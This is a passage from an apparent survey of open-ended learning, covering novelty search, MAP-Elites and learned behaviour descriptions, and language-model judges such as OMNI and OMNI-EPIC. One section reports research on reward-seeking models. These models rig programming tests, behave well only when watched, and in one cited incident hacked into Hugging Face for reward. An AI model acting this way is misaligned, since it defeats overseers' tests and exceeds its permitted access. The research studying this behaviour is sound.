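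Several of the experiments described earlier evaluated agents with a measure they were not trained on. For example, Burda and colleagues used game scores only to evaluate their curious agents. A second measure can reveal overfitting even when it is a different version of the same formula, as with the agents that Lidayan and colleagues trained on entropy.

Roth and colleagues recommend using more than one specification and examining task performance in detail, because an average can hide serious losses. If a system improves by 1 point on the common 95% of cases and gets 15 points worse on the rare 5%, its average still rises by 0.2 points. This matters a great deal in open-ended learning, where the artifact that eventually proves important may be rare.

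Of the 74 papers surveyed, 62 tried to improve a specification and 48 examined how the attempt affected other measures. Fifty-nine did not recommend how developers should use such measurements. The survey favoured heavily cited papers on fairness, robustness and particular capabilities, so it does not show how often researchers in open-ended learning make these checks.

A second measure also has weaknesses. It may miss the same things the formula misses, as would happen if researchers checked the household robot by counting the objects it had moved. It also stops being independent once they use it to decide which version of a system to develop further. And two reasonable measures can give conflicting results because they reflect different purposes. Roth and colleagues note that some common formulas for fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, and the same may well be true of formulas for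 what is interesting.

The results are even harder to interpret because a learner may collect good stepping stones for a long time without making progress on chores. A fairer test would compare how quickly two learners learn a set of new tasks, one starting with the archive and the other with nothing. If the archive doesn't help with any of the tasks, it is harder to argue that it contains stepping stones.

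Banzhaf and colleagues describe a statistical test for open-ended evolution that a few computer models have passed. Over long runs, however, these models remain far less diverse and complex than natural systems, which raises doubts about the test.

### Does more varied training help?

Training a learner in many environments probably helps against tricks that depend on a particular maze or game, because those tricks should earn less reward when the environment varies. Recent work on training language models by reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt that it helps against all tricks.

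Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common as a model trains, and tests it across several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on its conclusions. Co-author Meinke distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat in the racing game hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it notices that it could rig the tests for a programming task but does the task properly because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

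An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, offers a toy model of why variety could favour this kind of reasoning. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not, and tracks how well each approach works, how fast it improves with practice, and how much of that improvement carries over to other environments. If a learner has 1,000 practice sessions in a single environment, it could practise either a local trick or a general strategy in all of them. If the sessions are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practise each local trick in at most 10 sessions, but it can still practise a strategy that works everywhere in all 1,000.

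In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could take over even when it was rare at first, as long as the environments were diverse enough. It also had to give an advantage on average and carry over at least as well as local skills did. According to the post, the details shouldn't be taken too seriously, since the model assumes, among other things, that getting better at one approach never helps with the other. One reader commented that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Diverse environments should therefore favour general skills of every kind, including the ones an open-ended learner is supposed to acquire.

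Experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both studies compared models at different stages of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

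The prediction matters little for the small networks in the maze experiments. They cannot represent how a program scores them, although they can still overfit a novelty formula as the boat overfitted its reward. The prediction matters more for open-ended learners built on language models. Such a learner may practise in hundreds of environments, but if the same novelty formula scores it in all of them, it will keep practising anything that raises its score regardless of the environment. Varying the environments would then do little about a flaw in the formula.

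Reward-seeking would also weaken the check with a second measure. Meinke argues that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and badly when they expect graders to be absent or easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in pursuit of high reward, although training had surely never rewarded that particular action. Such a learner might recognize a chore test as a test and do well on it, even if the search had never used that test.

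## Choosing, combining and learning the description of behaviour

If a novelty formula rewards the wrong differences, the least drastic remedy is to keep the formula and change what it measures. Designers can choose the measurements more carefully, use two sets of them at once, or have a program learn them from data, people's judgements or the performance of other agents. Each of these methods replaces some of the designer's guesswork with another influence, which can mislead a search in its own way.

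### One best example of each kind

Many of these remedies come from work on quality diversity, the search for the best example of each of many different kinds of behaviour. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe one of its main algorithms, MAP-Elites. The user first chooses a measure of performance and a few features that should vary. For robot designs, these might be speed as the performance, and height and weight as the features. Dividing height and weight into ten ranges each gives a grid of 100 cells, and the program then fills it as follows:

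1. It generates some random designs, tests them and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the fastest.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy of the design in it.
3. It tests the copy to find its speed, height and weight.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower design, the copy goes in and any previous occupant is discarded. Otherwise, the program discards the copy.
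5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time.

In MAP-Elites, a tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots, so it survives even if every small robot is faster. A copy can also land far from its parent's cell, so a design in one cell can be a stepping stone to a design in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better designs for each cell than separate searches did.

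However, the grid's axes determine which differences the program can collect. Suppose a rolling robot and a hopping robot have the same height and weight. If the rolling robot is even slightly faster, the program deletes the hopping one, although hopping might have been a better starting point for climbing stairs. A third axis for how a robot moves would keep both, but each axis with ten ranges multiplies the number of cells by ten. Six such axes make a million cells, so users have to leave most differences out.

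Hand-chosen features are still common. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines the problem with a grid of this kind and gives a walking robot's footfall pattern as an example description. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a new way to train varied agents but takes the description as given and treats learning one as a complementary problem.

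### Endpoints and directions

The differences people want to collect may have little to do with performance. Breeding robots with different numbers of legs, for example, doesn't in itself produce better walkers. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) tested how much this matters by having simulated robots drive through mazes with several routes to the goal. The aim was to collect as many different ways of driving as possible, each bringing the robot as close to the goal as it could.

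Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptions of a robot's behaviour in a maze. One recorded the robot's endpoint, as in the original maze experiments. The other divided the run into fifths and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns. They call the endpoint description aligned with quality, because a search that keeps finding new endpoints will eventually find the goal. The direction description is not aligned, since robots could produce all 1,024 patterns without ever reaching the goal.

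They measured success with the QD-score, which adds up the best performance in every cell:

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the best performance found in cell i, or zero if the cell is empty. A run that fills ten cells with robots at 1,000 points each scores 10,000, and one that fills 100 cells with robots at 200 points each scores 20,000. In this study, the cells were always the 1,024 direction patterns, whichever description had guided the search. Performance depended on the length of the shortest drivable route from the robot's endpoint to the goal, which the algorithms never had access to. When they used performance at all, they measured it by straight-line distance, which can lead a robot into a dead end.

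The study compared fifteen treatments:

- One selected robots only for stopping close to the goal.
- Ten came from running five algorithms with each description separately. The five were novelty search, novelty search with local competition (which also rewards a robot for outperforming the 20 robots most like it), MAP-Elites, and two variants of MAP-Elites. One variant chose novel parents more often, and the other kept a second robot in each cell.
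- Four used both descriptions at once.

Each treatment had 20 runs in each of three mazes, for a total of 900 runs. Runs lasted 250,000 trials in the small maze and a million in the two harder mazes, called gauntlets, which had strict time limits and more dead ends. The routes through the asymmetric gauntlet varied in difficulty, while those through the symmetric gauntlet were all about equally hard.

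In the small maze, every treatment found the goal in every run. The highest QD-scores, close to the maximum of 1,024,000, came from local competition with the direction description and from three of the treatments that used both descriptions. Searches guided by endpoint scored lower. Most runs of MAP-Elites with the direction description scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs had perfect diversity, with every cell filled, but many of the robots only drove around inside the main dead end.

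In the asymmetric gauntlet, searches using either description alone scored similarly. One combined treatment scored clearly higher than the rest. It rewarded robots for reaching new endpoints, showing new direction patterns and outperforming robots with similar direction patterns.

In the symmetric gauntlet, searches guided by endpoint alone scored significantly higher than those guided by direction alone, even though the score counted direction patterns. The best combined treatment and local competition with endpoints had similar final scores, with no significant difference, but the combined treatment reached high scores sooner. Searches guided by direction improved quickly at first and then levelled off at a low score.

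Pugh and colleagues also measured how far each run got along the four routes of each gauntlet. Every treatment guided by direction alone did worse than selecting for closeness to the goal. In the symmetric gauntlet, only one of these treatments completed any routes, and it completed two across 20 runs. All treatments that included endpoints did better than selecting for closeness, but adding direction patterns to endpoints tended to reduce progress along the routes.

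### Why two descriptions helped

A robot can produce many direction patterns without leaving the first dead end, so rewarding novelty of direction does little to move the search past it. Competition between similar robots doesn't help much either if it rewards straight-line closeness to the goal. Rewarding novelty of endpoint does lead the search out of dead ends, but it doesn't reward a robot for reaching a familiar place in an unusual way.

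Suppose one robot enters a new corridor using a common pattern of directions, while another stops in a familiar dead end after an unusual series of turns. A search guided by direction would tend to drop the first robot, and one guided by endpoint would tend to drop the second. The best combined treatment can keep both, because it ranks a robot below another only if the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search can then try unusual patterns beyond the dead end.

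Merging the two descriptions into one longer list would be less practical for MAP-Elites. With 1,024 places and 1,024 direction patterns, a grid of all combinations has more than a million cells, while two separate grids have 2,048 in total. The two-grid version of MAP-Elites tries every new robot in both grids and may keep it in one, both or neither.

Pugh and colleagues suggest checking whether a description is aligned by running novelty search with that description alone. If the description is aligned, the search should at least beat one that selects for the goal. This test is sensible when there is a goal, but an open-ended learner has none. Its designer could run the test on sample tasks, but a description that leads to good performance on those may not do so on whatever the learner encounters later.

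### Deriving the measurements from a list of objects

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) automates part of the choice of description. The designer lists the groups of things in a task, such as robots, a prey animal or a charging station, and the properties of each that can change. A program then calculates the size of each group, its average properties, how spread out it is and how far it is from the other groups. It records each measurement's average over the run and its final value, and adds the length of the run, so ten measurements give a description of 21 numbers.

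The program puts all the measurements on a common scale and can also weight each one by its mutual information with the task score, a measure of how well one predicts the other. The weight is the mutual information plus 0.25. In a task where robots share a charging station, average energy had a mutual information of 1.58 and so a weight of 1.83. A measurement unrelated to the task score would have a weight of 0.25, about a seventh as much.

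Gomes and colleagues tested this on the charging task, on a group of predators chasing prey, and on robots that had to escape through a gate that closed 15 seconds after the first robot passed. Novelty search combined with the task score found better solutions than selection by task score alone, with either hand-made or derived descriptions. The hand-made descriptions did slightly better than the weighted derived ones in the charging and gate tasks, but the researchers saw no clear difference in how the best robots behaved. The hand-made description for the gate task left out the measurement most informative about success, which was whether the gate was closing at the end.

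The weights significantly affected the best scores only in the charging task. Gomes and colleagues could not explain why, but in the 2013 experiments on the same task, a description that included speed had led novelty search away from behaviours that kept robots alive.

The designer still decides what to list, so the program will never measure a crack in the floor if nobody lists it. The weights also make the method depend on the goal again, because the program needs a task score to calculate them. A measurement that matters only for a skill the robots have not yet learned will have little connection with their present scores, so it will get a low weight.

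### Letting a program compress what the robot records

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes AURORA, which needs no list of objects. AURORA trains an autoencoder on raw data from each robot, such as a picture taken at the end of a run. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Those numbers, ten by default, become the behaviour description.

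The program alternates between searching for new behaviours and retraining the autoencoder on the behaviours in its archive. Retraining changes how the autoencoder describes behaviours, so the program then recalculates every description. It keeps archived behaviours a minimum distance apart instead of using a grid, and adjusts this distance to keep the archive near a chosen size.

Grillotti and Cully ran AURORA 20 times on each of three simulated tasks: driving in a maze, walking on six legs, and pushing a puck with a robotic arm. They compared it with a similar algorithm that used a hand-made description, the final position of the robot or puck. AURORA covered nearly as many final positions without being given that description. It also found behaviours that differed in ways the hand-made description ignored. In some runs it made the six-legged robot roll onto its back, and it moved the puck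 to the same places by more varied paths. In the puck task, though, its best behaviours for each final position performed worse on average than the other algorithm's.

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) later also found that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites. AURORA's success still depends on what the data contain and what the autoencoder keeps. With a description of only two numbers, it found a narrower range of final orientations for the six-legged robot than with a longer description.

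An autoencoder trained to minimize its average error over a picture tends to record large changes before small ones, even when the small ones matter more. If a robot picks up a key that covers four pixels of a 64 by 64 picture, only about 0.1% of the picture changes, whereas a change in the lighting alters all of it. If the autoencoder can use only a few numbers to describe the picture, they will probably describe the lighting. Random static is less of a problem than it was for pixel distances, because a description of ten numbers can't record thousands of unrelated pixels.

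Static could cause trouble again if the program favoured whatever the autoencoder reconstructed badly, as one version of AURORA did when choosing parents. In the walking task, that version's coverage fell after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that it filled the archive with outliers, which made the autoencoder worse.

### Recording what an agent does in each situation

Another approach is to describe the agent's actions instead of what a camera sees. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, point out that what novelty search explores depends on the beliefs of whoever chose the description. They examine a more general description, which records the action an agent takes in each of a fixed set of situations. This requires no theory of the task, but someone still has to choose the situations and how to weight them. The records of two agents can also differ only in a situation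 that neither ever reaches, and Raisbeck and colleagues argue that such agents should count as the same.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) avoids that problem by using only situations the agent encounters. It starts from how often an agent takes each action in each state, giving earlier steps more weight. Two robots that visit the same rooms equally often but press a button in different rooms therefore get different descriptions. AutoQD converts each agent's weighted frequencies into a long list of averages, chosen so that the distance between two lists approximates the difference between the two agents' frequencies. It then reduces the lists to the few numbers that best capture how the archived agents differ, and updates this reduction as the archive grows.

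Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that AutoQD found varied, capable agents in several simulated movement tasks without a hand-made description of behaviour. They prove that the distances become accurate as the program collects more runs and uses longer lists, but the proof does not cover the short descriptions that guide the search.

When shortening the lists, the program gives more weight to agents with higher task scores. This keeps it from using its few numbers to distinguish ways of falling over, but the description may lose a difference found mainly among low-scoring agents, even if one of those agents is a stepping stone.

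### Descriptions that branch

In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) question whether any single description can be enough. They worked with Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life that produces stripes, spots and shapes resembling small creatures. Their program chose a target description, took the earlier pattern whose description was closest, and randomly changed the settings that had produced it.

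One study compared five ways of describing a Lenia pattern with eight numbers, three designed by hand and two learned from a large collection of patterns. A search using any one description found patterns that varied widely by that description but little by the others. With a description meant to capture texture in general, the search found only vertical stripes of different widths.

Their alternative, HOLMES, starts with one autoencoder and adds more as it finds new kinds of pattern. When the first one stops improving, the program freezes it, divides the patterns into two groups, and trains a new autoencoder for each group, which can reuse features from the old one. After 11 splits there are 23 autoencoders, and the ones at the ends of the branches describe very different features. By contrast, when a single autoencoder trained throughout the search, its features stopped changing after about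 200 patterns.

The branches also let a user steer the search. After each split, a simulated user scored the branches by how many patterns of a preferred type they contained, giving about 66 scores in a run of 5,000 experiments. One simulated user preferred compact, creature-like patterns, and another preferred patterns that spread without limit. The search with a single autoencoder found many varieties of the first type but few of the second. Without guidance, HOLMES found more variety than random search in both types, and guidance further increased the variety of the preferred type.

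Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that HOLMES is rigid, because it always splits patterns into two groups and never moves the boundary afterwards. A poor early split could therefore separate related patterns for the rest of the run. Every branch also learns by compression, so all of them may leave out a small but important detail. The simulated users knew from the start which type of pattern they wanted, while a scientist looking for something unknown might change their mind after seeing the first results.

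### Asking which two are more alike

People can shape a description without having to write it. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a judge sees three artifacts and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program adjusts its description to fit the answers. If the judge picks the second, the program reduces the loss

loss = max(0, m + d₁₂ − d₁₃)

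where d₁₂ and d₁₃ are the distances from the first artifact to the second and third, and m is a margin. If m is 1, d₁₂ is 2 and d₁₃ is 2.5, the loss is 0.5, so the program moves the second artifact closer or the third further away. Once d₁₃ is at least 3, the loss is zero. The program keeps asking for judgements as the search finds better artifacts, because differences between early, clumsy artifacts may not be the ones that matter later.

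Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a robotic arm and a maze, where the judgments came from a formula that compared true positions. The table gives QD-scores measured by true position. For AURORA, it shows the best of four versions in each column.

| Where the description came from | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
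| Compression (AURORA) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Judgements of random artifacts, before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Judgements throughout the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

With judgements throughout, the search found almost as much as it did with the true positions, but kept less of it. In the maze, the final archive was worth only about half as much as everything the search had found. Presumably the learned description often put robots with different positions in the same cell, where the program kept only one.

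AURORA did much worse on the arm than its original results suggest. This may be partly because Ding and colleagues ran every method on MAP-Elites, whereas AURORA normally adjusts the spacing of its archive. The tests also favoured the method that used similarity judgements, because the simulated judge used the same positions as the final score. They show that a program can recover a known description from answers about similarity, but not whether people's answers lead to a useful one.

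The third test, which was to produce varied images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, used real human data indirectly. The similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model of how people judge images. DreamSim also measured the variety of the results as the average distance between images, which rose from 0.41 to 0.52, but a search guided by DreamSim ought to do well on that measure.

A blind study with 50 people is better evidence. About 67% of responses rated the new method's images as more diverse, against 25% for the best images from ordinary random generation. The new method's images were also preferred in 58% of responses, against 32% for the others. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method and also finds that feedback brings descriptions closer to what people want than compression alone does.

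The resulting description depends on what the raters notice. They may judge two engines that look alike but work on different principles to be nearly the same, and two that differ only in their paint to be very different. Raters can also disagree about what matters, and a single description averages over their disagreements. Using a trained model as the judge is cheaper, but adds the model's mistakes. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which concerns the search for new sounds, similarly notes that descriptions from classifiers can inherit biases from their training data.

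### Comparing environments by how they rank agents

An open-ended learner that invents its own tasks needs a description of tasks as well as of behaviour. POET generates obstacle courses while training two-legged robots to cross them. Its first version described each course by a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps, so a new type of obstacle could not count as new. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a record of how well different robots do on the course.

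The program tests every current and archived robot on the course. It treats all scores below a lower limit as equal, and does the same for scores above an upper limit, because a robot learns little from a course that is far too hard or already easy for it. It then replaces the scores with ranks from −0.5 for the worst robot to 0.5 for the best. The novelty of a course is its average distance from the five courses with the most similar rankings.

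Suppose robots A, B and C finish in that order on a flat course, giving the ranks (0.5, 0, −0.5). If they finish in the same order on a slope, the distance between the two courses is zero, however different the courses look. C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. If C wins on a course full of stumps, with A second and B third, the ranks are (0, −0.5, 0.5) and the distance from the flat course is about 1.2.

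This method produced courses of the original type that were as varied and difficult as those produced with the hand-made description, but it needed about 82% more computation. Unlike the hand-made description, it also works for courses that nobody knows how to describe, so Wang and colleagues let small neural networks draw the landscape, which allowed far more varied shapes than stumps and gaps.

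Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the robots so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, which they attribute to its limited supply of obstacles. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. The comparison doesn't show how much the rankings contributed, because the enhanced version also had richer landscapes and a better rule for moving robots between courses.

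The rankings depend on which robots are available. If all the robots have the same gait and differ only in strength, most courses will rank them from strongest to weakest. A course that requires a completely different gait may then get the same ranking as the others, because no robot in the set has that gait. The description becomes richer as the robots become more varied, but if they grow alike, the formula can no longer distinguish new kinds of course from old ones.

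## Letting people or foundation models judge what is interesting

However a system describes behaviour, it still uses a formula to determine what counts as new. Other remedies leave some or all of that decision to a judge of whether an artifact seems worth pursuing. The judge was at first a person looking at a screen, but since 2023 it has often been a foundation model, a large model trained on broad human-made data.

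### Choosing by eye

In interactive evolution, a program shows a person a panel of artifacts, the person picks the ones to breed from, and the program fills the next panel with their offspring. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images, showed 15 at a time. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and others could breed from it. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that visitors bred an image of a skull in only 74 generations and one of a butterfly in 90, though nobody had set either image as a goal. A program that evolved images with the skull as its goal failed in all 20 attempts.

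The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, which had to reproduce one particular picture, while visitors could stop at anything that looked good. Still, the images visitors liked along the way turned out to be stepping stones to the skull.

Woolley and Stanley then combined human choice with novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. Their program shows the user the paths of 12 robots. The user selects the promising ones and gives one of three commands:

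- *Step* breeds the next panel directly from the selected robots.
- *Novelty* runs novelty search from them until it has found at least 12 robots that behave unlike any seen earlier in the session.
- *Optimize* runs an ordinary goal-seeking search from them.

Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. In the hard maze they needed 7,481 trials on average, while novelty search alone needed 33,320. They made about 32 choices per run, most of them *Novelty*, and took less than seven minutes, including computing time. Their robots also had simpler networks.

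The users could see the whole maze, which might explain their success. To check, Woolley and Stanley ran a goal-seeking search that rewarded robots for passing a series of waypoints along the correct route. This search still needed 26,954 trials, so knowing the route explains only part of the users' advantage. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed subtler signs, such as a smooth path or a needless loop. That seems plausible, but a robot's path through a maze is unusually easy to read. They expect people to spot similar signs in walking robots, such as a promising leg swing in a robot that falls over, but they did not test this.

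People also get tired. Woolley and Stanley cite a survey which found that a session of interactive evolution typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder got around this by spreading the work over many visitors, and the maze program by using novelty search for most of the exploring. But a learner with a large pool of tasks would need far more judgements. One person working at the maze users' pace of about 13 seconds per choice would need about four hours to judge all 1,128 tasks in the first experiment below once. The answers would also go out of date as the learner improved.

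### A language model as a filter

OMNI, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the human judge with a language model. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned some of their sense of what is interesting. OMNI combines the model's judgments with learning progress, because a task can be interesting in general but far too hard for the learner.

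The version for a fixed list of tasks works as follows:

1. The system regularly tests the agent and measures its learning progress on each task from recent changes in its success rate. It adjusts the success rates for what an agent acting at random would achieve, so that easy tasks do not look mastered from the start.
2. It gives each task a weight, which is higher the more progress the agent is making.
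3. It sends the language model a description of the environment, a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the tasks to be judged. The prompt also includes a few examples of how to choose. The model then predicts which tasks people would find interesting.
4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
5. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities of practising each task.

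Suppose the agent is making equal progress on 10 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, each with a weight of 1. With learning progress alone, the interesting tasks would get 10% of the practice. After step 4, the boring tasks have a combined weight of 0.09, so the interesting ones get 10/10.09 of the practice, or about 99%.

The model can therefore lower a task's priority but cannot raise it. An agent that is making no progress on an interesting task will still get little practice at it. If the model wrongly classifies a stepping stone as boring, the agent will hardly ever practise it unless the model later reclassifies it.

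### The OMNI experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, the simple game modelled on Minecraft, after removing the need to find food and fight enemies. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones a set number of times, such as collecting five pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks represented ones far too hard for the agent, and the program counted every attempt at them as a failure. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting.

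The second test used BabyAI, a small grid world in which an agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. It had 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 judged which were interesting. The third used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. There, GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them.

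The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% of the time in the kitchen.

| Test | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
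| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent trained with OMNI learned nearly all the interesting tasks. It also learned about 68 of the boring ones with almost no direct practice at them, while the agent that followed learning progress alone learned about 46. This is probably because tools require materials, so an agent that practises making tools also repeatedly practises collecting wood. The boring tasks were redundant in this game, and skipping them did not harm the agent's learning.

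But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring. They also tried two other kinds of boring task, combinations of interesting tasks and the same task in different words, and OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. When they replaced the language model with an oracle, an idealized judge of their own design, the results hardly changed. The models could evidently recognize the kinds of repetition the researchers had in mind. Recognizing that an odd-looking task will lead to something worthwhile is much harder, and a list of useful tasks and obvious repeats does not test that.

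The kitchen result may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The agent that followed learning progress alone got tasks that a program had assembled at random, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, and most of these were too hard. GPT-4 was shown what the agent had managed so far and could suggest something simpler, such as picking up a knife. A model that proposed sensible, easy tasks without considering whether they were interesting might have done nearly as well.

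GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models judge what is interesting. OMNI's design has stayed relevant for longer.

### Writing the environments too

OMNI could choose only among tasks that its three environments allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) partly removed this limit by having language models write the environments as code.

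The system keeps an archive of tasks, including ones the agents failed to learn, and stores each as a written description and a program. To create a new task, the system picks an archived task at random, finds the ones most similar to it, and shows them to a language model, which describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.

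The model that proposed the task saw only a small part of the archive, so a second judgement is needed. A model compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the whole archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of an agent that learned a similar task. A short program, also written by a model, then checks whether the agent succeeded. This program is separate from the reward, so the agent has no incentive to exploit it. If the agent fails, the system can make the task easier and try again before archiving the task as a failure.

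In one run with a simulated wheeled robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected one more as uninteresting. Some later tasks built on earlier ones. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

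Faldor and colleagues also tested a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor used the second judge. Its tasks were significantly less varied, as measured by a separate model that turns each task's description and code into a list of numbers. This is decent evidence that the judgement matters, but it doesn't show an effect on what agents learn, because these runs involved no training and the system assumed that agents had solved every task.

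Their measure of progress is weaker evidence. It counts new, solvable tasks, as in Enhanced POET, but only those that a foundation model judges interesting. The full system scored significantly higher on this measure, but it had used similar judgments to choose its tasks. The program that checks for success is another source of uncertainty, because its assessments matched people's only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. The archive therefore probably contains some stepping stones that no agent has reached.

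### Judging stories and poems

Language models can also classify artifacts. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to apply MAP-Elites, which keeps the best example in each cell of a grid, to creative writing. One language model is given a few existing texts and writes another like them, and a second model judges the result. For a story about a spy and a politician, the second model is prompted with the question of whether the text is a good story on that subject, and its probability of answering yes is the quality score. A similar question is used to place the story on a scale from romance to horror.

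The method beat every alternative on the QD-score, the sum of the best quality in every cell, when the model supplied the scores. When people rated the stories and opinion pieces, the lead almost disappeared. The method got 0.772 on a human version of the score, while the simplest alternative, which prompted a model repeatedly with the same three examples, got 0.767. Texts from the simplest alternative also had a slightly higher average quality rating. The raters were members of the research team and some colleagues, who did not know which method had produced which text.

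The model was good at sorting texts into categories. It agreed with people 83% of the time on the new method's texts, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. Its quality scores mostly rose with people's ratings, but the connection weakened for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rated highly but people did not. Unreliable scores in this range are a particular problem because MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell.

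In one test, GPT-4 both wrote poems and rated them from 1 to 10. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five forms, such as haiku and limerick, and five tones. Evolving the poems gave a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for simply asking for 200 poems. But when the prompts specified a form and tone, evolving poems did about as well as asking for each combination from scratch. Much of the benefit in this test may therefore have come from explicitly asking for variety.

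Someone also has to choose the grid's axes. In one experiment, the grid sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which a writer would care about. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model which differences people would find interesting, and report early tests of this.

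### Comparing a model's judgement with mathematicians' choices

Research agents have since begun using models as judges. *What makes a theorem interesting?* lists two systems from 2026 for mathematical discovery that rely on the verdicts of critic agents. One of them, Moonshine, generates conjectures. The paper's author, Silvère Gangloff, also tested such judgements against what mathematicians had singled out.

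The main test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. A language model rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. When it saw only the statements, it ranked a randomly chosen listed theorem above a randomly chosen unlisted one from the same field 76% of the time. A weighted combination of simple measurements, such as the length of the proof compared with the statement, did so 78% of the time. Combining the model's ratings with the measurements raised this to 81%, so each captured something the other missed. When the model also saw the proofs, it did about as well as the measurements on main results and better on theorems from curated lists.

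Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. This supports the common objection that model judges favour what people already find interesting. An unfamiliar but fruitful idea would not be in any canon.

However, the model can clearly judge results it has never seen, rather than simply remembering famous papers. It was better at picking out the results that authors highlighted in their introductions for papers published after its release than for those from 2010 to 2018. Gangloff attributes this improvement to gaps in the older sources, so it doesn't mean that new papers are easier to judge.

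The judge did less well on two harder tests that are closer to what an open-ended learner needs. In the first, another language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 notable theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the trivial variants excluded, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. A learner that used this judge to choose among slight variations on its own work would still often pick the wrong one.

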